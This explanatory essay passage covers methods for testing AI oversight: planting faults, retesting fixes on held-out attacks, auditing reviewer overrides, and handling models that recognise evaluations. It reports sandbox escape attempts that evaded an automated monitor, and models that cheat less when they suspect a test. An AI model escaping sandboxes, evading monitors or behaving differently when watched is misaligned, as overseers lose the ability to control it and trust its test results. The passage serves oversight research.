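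Where the tester plants the fault also matters. Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues (2026), in *VITAL*, propose a way to validate AI agents in drug development. In one of their examples, an agent that ranks hospitals and clinics as sites for a clinical trial might collect the right enrolment records but fail to pass on each site's current capacity. The person who approves the final ranking would see a plausible list with nothing obviously missing. Burugupalli and colleagues therefore want companies to check whether reviewers can still see and challenge a failure at the point where they are supposed to act.

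Planting errors takes few resources compared with retraining a model. It mainly requires writing realistic faults, taking up reviewers' time, and making sure that no fault escapes the test. A company can easily game the test by planting obvious faults or by reusing old ones until reviewers recognize them. Someone can also warn the reviewers. In 2007, a US House committee held a hearing on whether an official email had tipped off airport screeners about covert tests.

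A capable AI agent might try to escape notice, unlike a fault planted by a tester. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested automated monitors against models trying to escape a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can do. The monitor saw the model's actions but not its written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. The 45% excludes the 64% of episodes in which the model refused to try, and AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Still, a monitor that did well a year ago on a fixed set of planted faults may be much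 less effective against a newer model.

### Retesting a fix on unseen cases

Red-teamers can show that their work influenced a system by holding back some attacks and, after the fix, testing them on both the old and new versions, much as Apollo did with Claude Code's automatic check. They also need to run harmless requests through both versions.

Randomly splitting the attacks, with half used to fix the model and half held back to test it, may not be strict enough. If testers find 200 attacks that are all rewordings of ten tricks, each trick will almost certainly appear in both halves, and the developer can pass by blocking those ten. Holding back every example of a few tricks is a harder test, because it measures whether the fix works on kinds of attack that weren't used to develop it.

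Holding back attacks means the testers have to find more than they hand over, and the developer has less information for fixing the system. Retesting too often can also make the results misleading. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a fix on the same 100 hidden attacks, and each version blocks half of such attacks on average. If the results vary independently, the best version will block about 59 of the 100 by luck. A developer that publishes only that result will seem to have made progress. The testers can prevent this by limiting the number of attempts or writing new attacks for the final round.

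### Checking whether overrides were right

In some jobs, the right answer becomes known later. A hospital learns which patients had cancer, and a bank which borrowers repaid. An organisation can log the AI's recommendation, the reviewer's decision and the eventual outcome, and count how many overrides were improvements.

If a reviewer overrides 60 of 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and is right 45 times, the overrides corrected 45 errors and introduced 15, for a net gain of 30 correct decisions. A log of overrides alone isn't enough to estimate what share of the AI's errors the reviewer caught. The organisation also has to check a random sample of the cases in which the reviewer agreed with the AI. If 4 out of 100 sampled agreements were wrong, the reviewer probably missed about 38 errors among all 940 agreements, and so caught roughly 54% of the AI's errors.

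Some outcomes are never observed. If a reviewer turns down a loan that the AI recommended, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. A bank could approve a small random share of these loans and accept the losses, but a hospital could hardly withhold treatment to see whether a doctor's override was right. Instead, it could ask independent experts to judge a sample of cases without telling them what the AI or the doctor decided.

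Logging overrides takes little effort, although following up the outcomes can take years. An organisation could inflate the results by counting trivial corrections, such as fixing a misspelled name, as successful overrides, or by letting reviewers mark their own work. If staff know that managers count wrong overrides, they may also stop intervening in doubtful cases, which would raise their success rate but let more errors through.

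### Harms that are too rare to count

These methods work best for faults that happen fairly often. Suppose an AI system causes a serious accident once in every 100,000 sessions and human review cuts that rate in half. To have a good chance of detecting the difference, a company would need nearly five million sessions with review and as many without. Users in the sessions without review would also face twice the risk, which may be unacceptable.

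Planted errors avoid this problem because the tester decides how many there are. But people miss a smaller share of targets when targets are common. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A company that plants faults in a tenth of its review queue may therefore measure a catch rate well above its reviewers' rate for a fault that appears once a month.

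Reviewers who know that a test is under way have another reason to pay attention. Telling them that tests will happen, but not when, is fairer than complete secrecy, and it could keep them more alert between tests. The measured catch rate would then apply only while the testing continued.

Oversight can also work without anybody intervening. A programmer may check a change twice because a colleague is going to read it, and the colleague then finds nothing to correct. To measure this deterrence, a company could tell a random half of its programmers that a person will review their next change, then compare the number of faults in the two groups' work before anyone reviews it. If the programmers who expect a review submit half as many faults, expecting a review has an effect that an override log would not show. The effect will probably fade if programmers learn that nobody reads their changes.

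### Models that recognise a test

Most of these methods compare how models behave in tests, so the results can mislead if models behave differently in real use. In one pre-release test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes, 凤凰网科技 reports. In AISI's technical report on its tests, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than they expected.

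A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes *evaluation awareness*, the ability to recognise a test, from *evaluation invariance*, behaving the same way whether or not the model believes it is in one. A model that recognises tests but doesn't change its behaviour would cause no trouble for testers. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5.2's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about how large the resulting changes were or whether they made the behaviour look better or worse.

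Two attempts to measure the effect seem to have produced conflicting results. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models at OpenAI and found that all of them did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured made a large difference. An incorrect description moved the model's score in the opposite direction from a correct one.

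By contrast, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that adding one line to an environment that tempts models to cheat cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The line described the environment as part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. The earlier Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. These results are tentative and come from a single environment. They may also fit with OpenAI's results, because the added line mentions behaviour and so hints to the model what the benchmark measures.

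A difference of this size could make an ablation misleading. Suppose two models both cheat 34% of the time when they don't suspect a test and 7% of the time when they do. One has had extra training on human labels, which happens to have made it better at recognising tests, so it suspects a test in 90% of episodes. The other does so in only 20%. In the evaluation, the first model would cheat in about 10% of episodes and the second in about 29%, so the labels would seem to have cut cheating by two-thirds. The labels did influence the first model, but they didn't make it more honest, because it would still cheat as often as the second when it didn't suspect a test.

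Testers can't rely on what models write to tell whether they have recognised an evaluation. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed awareness of one in only 2.3% of interactions. Making the tests more realistic helps. When AISI did this in simulations where Claude models worked as research assistants at an AI company, the models considered the possibility of a test substantially less often. But in later work, AISI still couldn't rule out that newer models had behaved differently because they recognised the evaluation.

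A developer can also compare test results with how its models behave in real use. OpenAI is starting to track the difference, and its *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes monitoring models during training and deployment as well as running fixed tests. Outsiders who see only the finished model can't make this comparison. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need the same access as employees, partly because many risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment. Apollo is working towards offering this service, so it stands to benefit, but an evaluator without such access would have to rely on the company's account of how its models behave outside tests.
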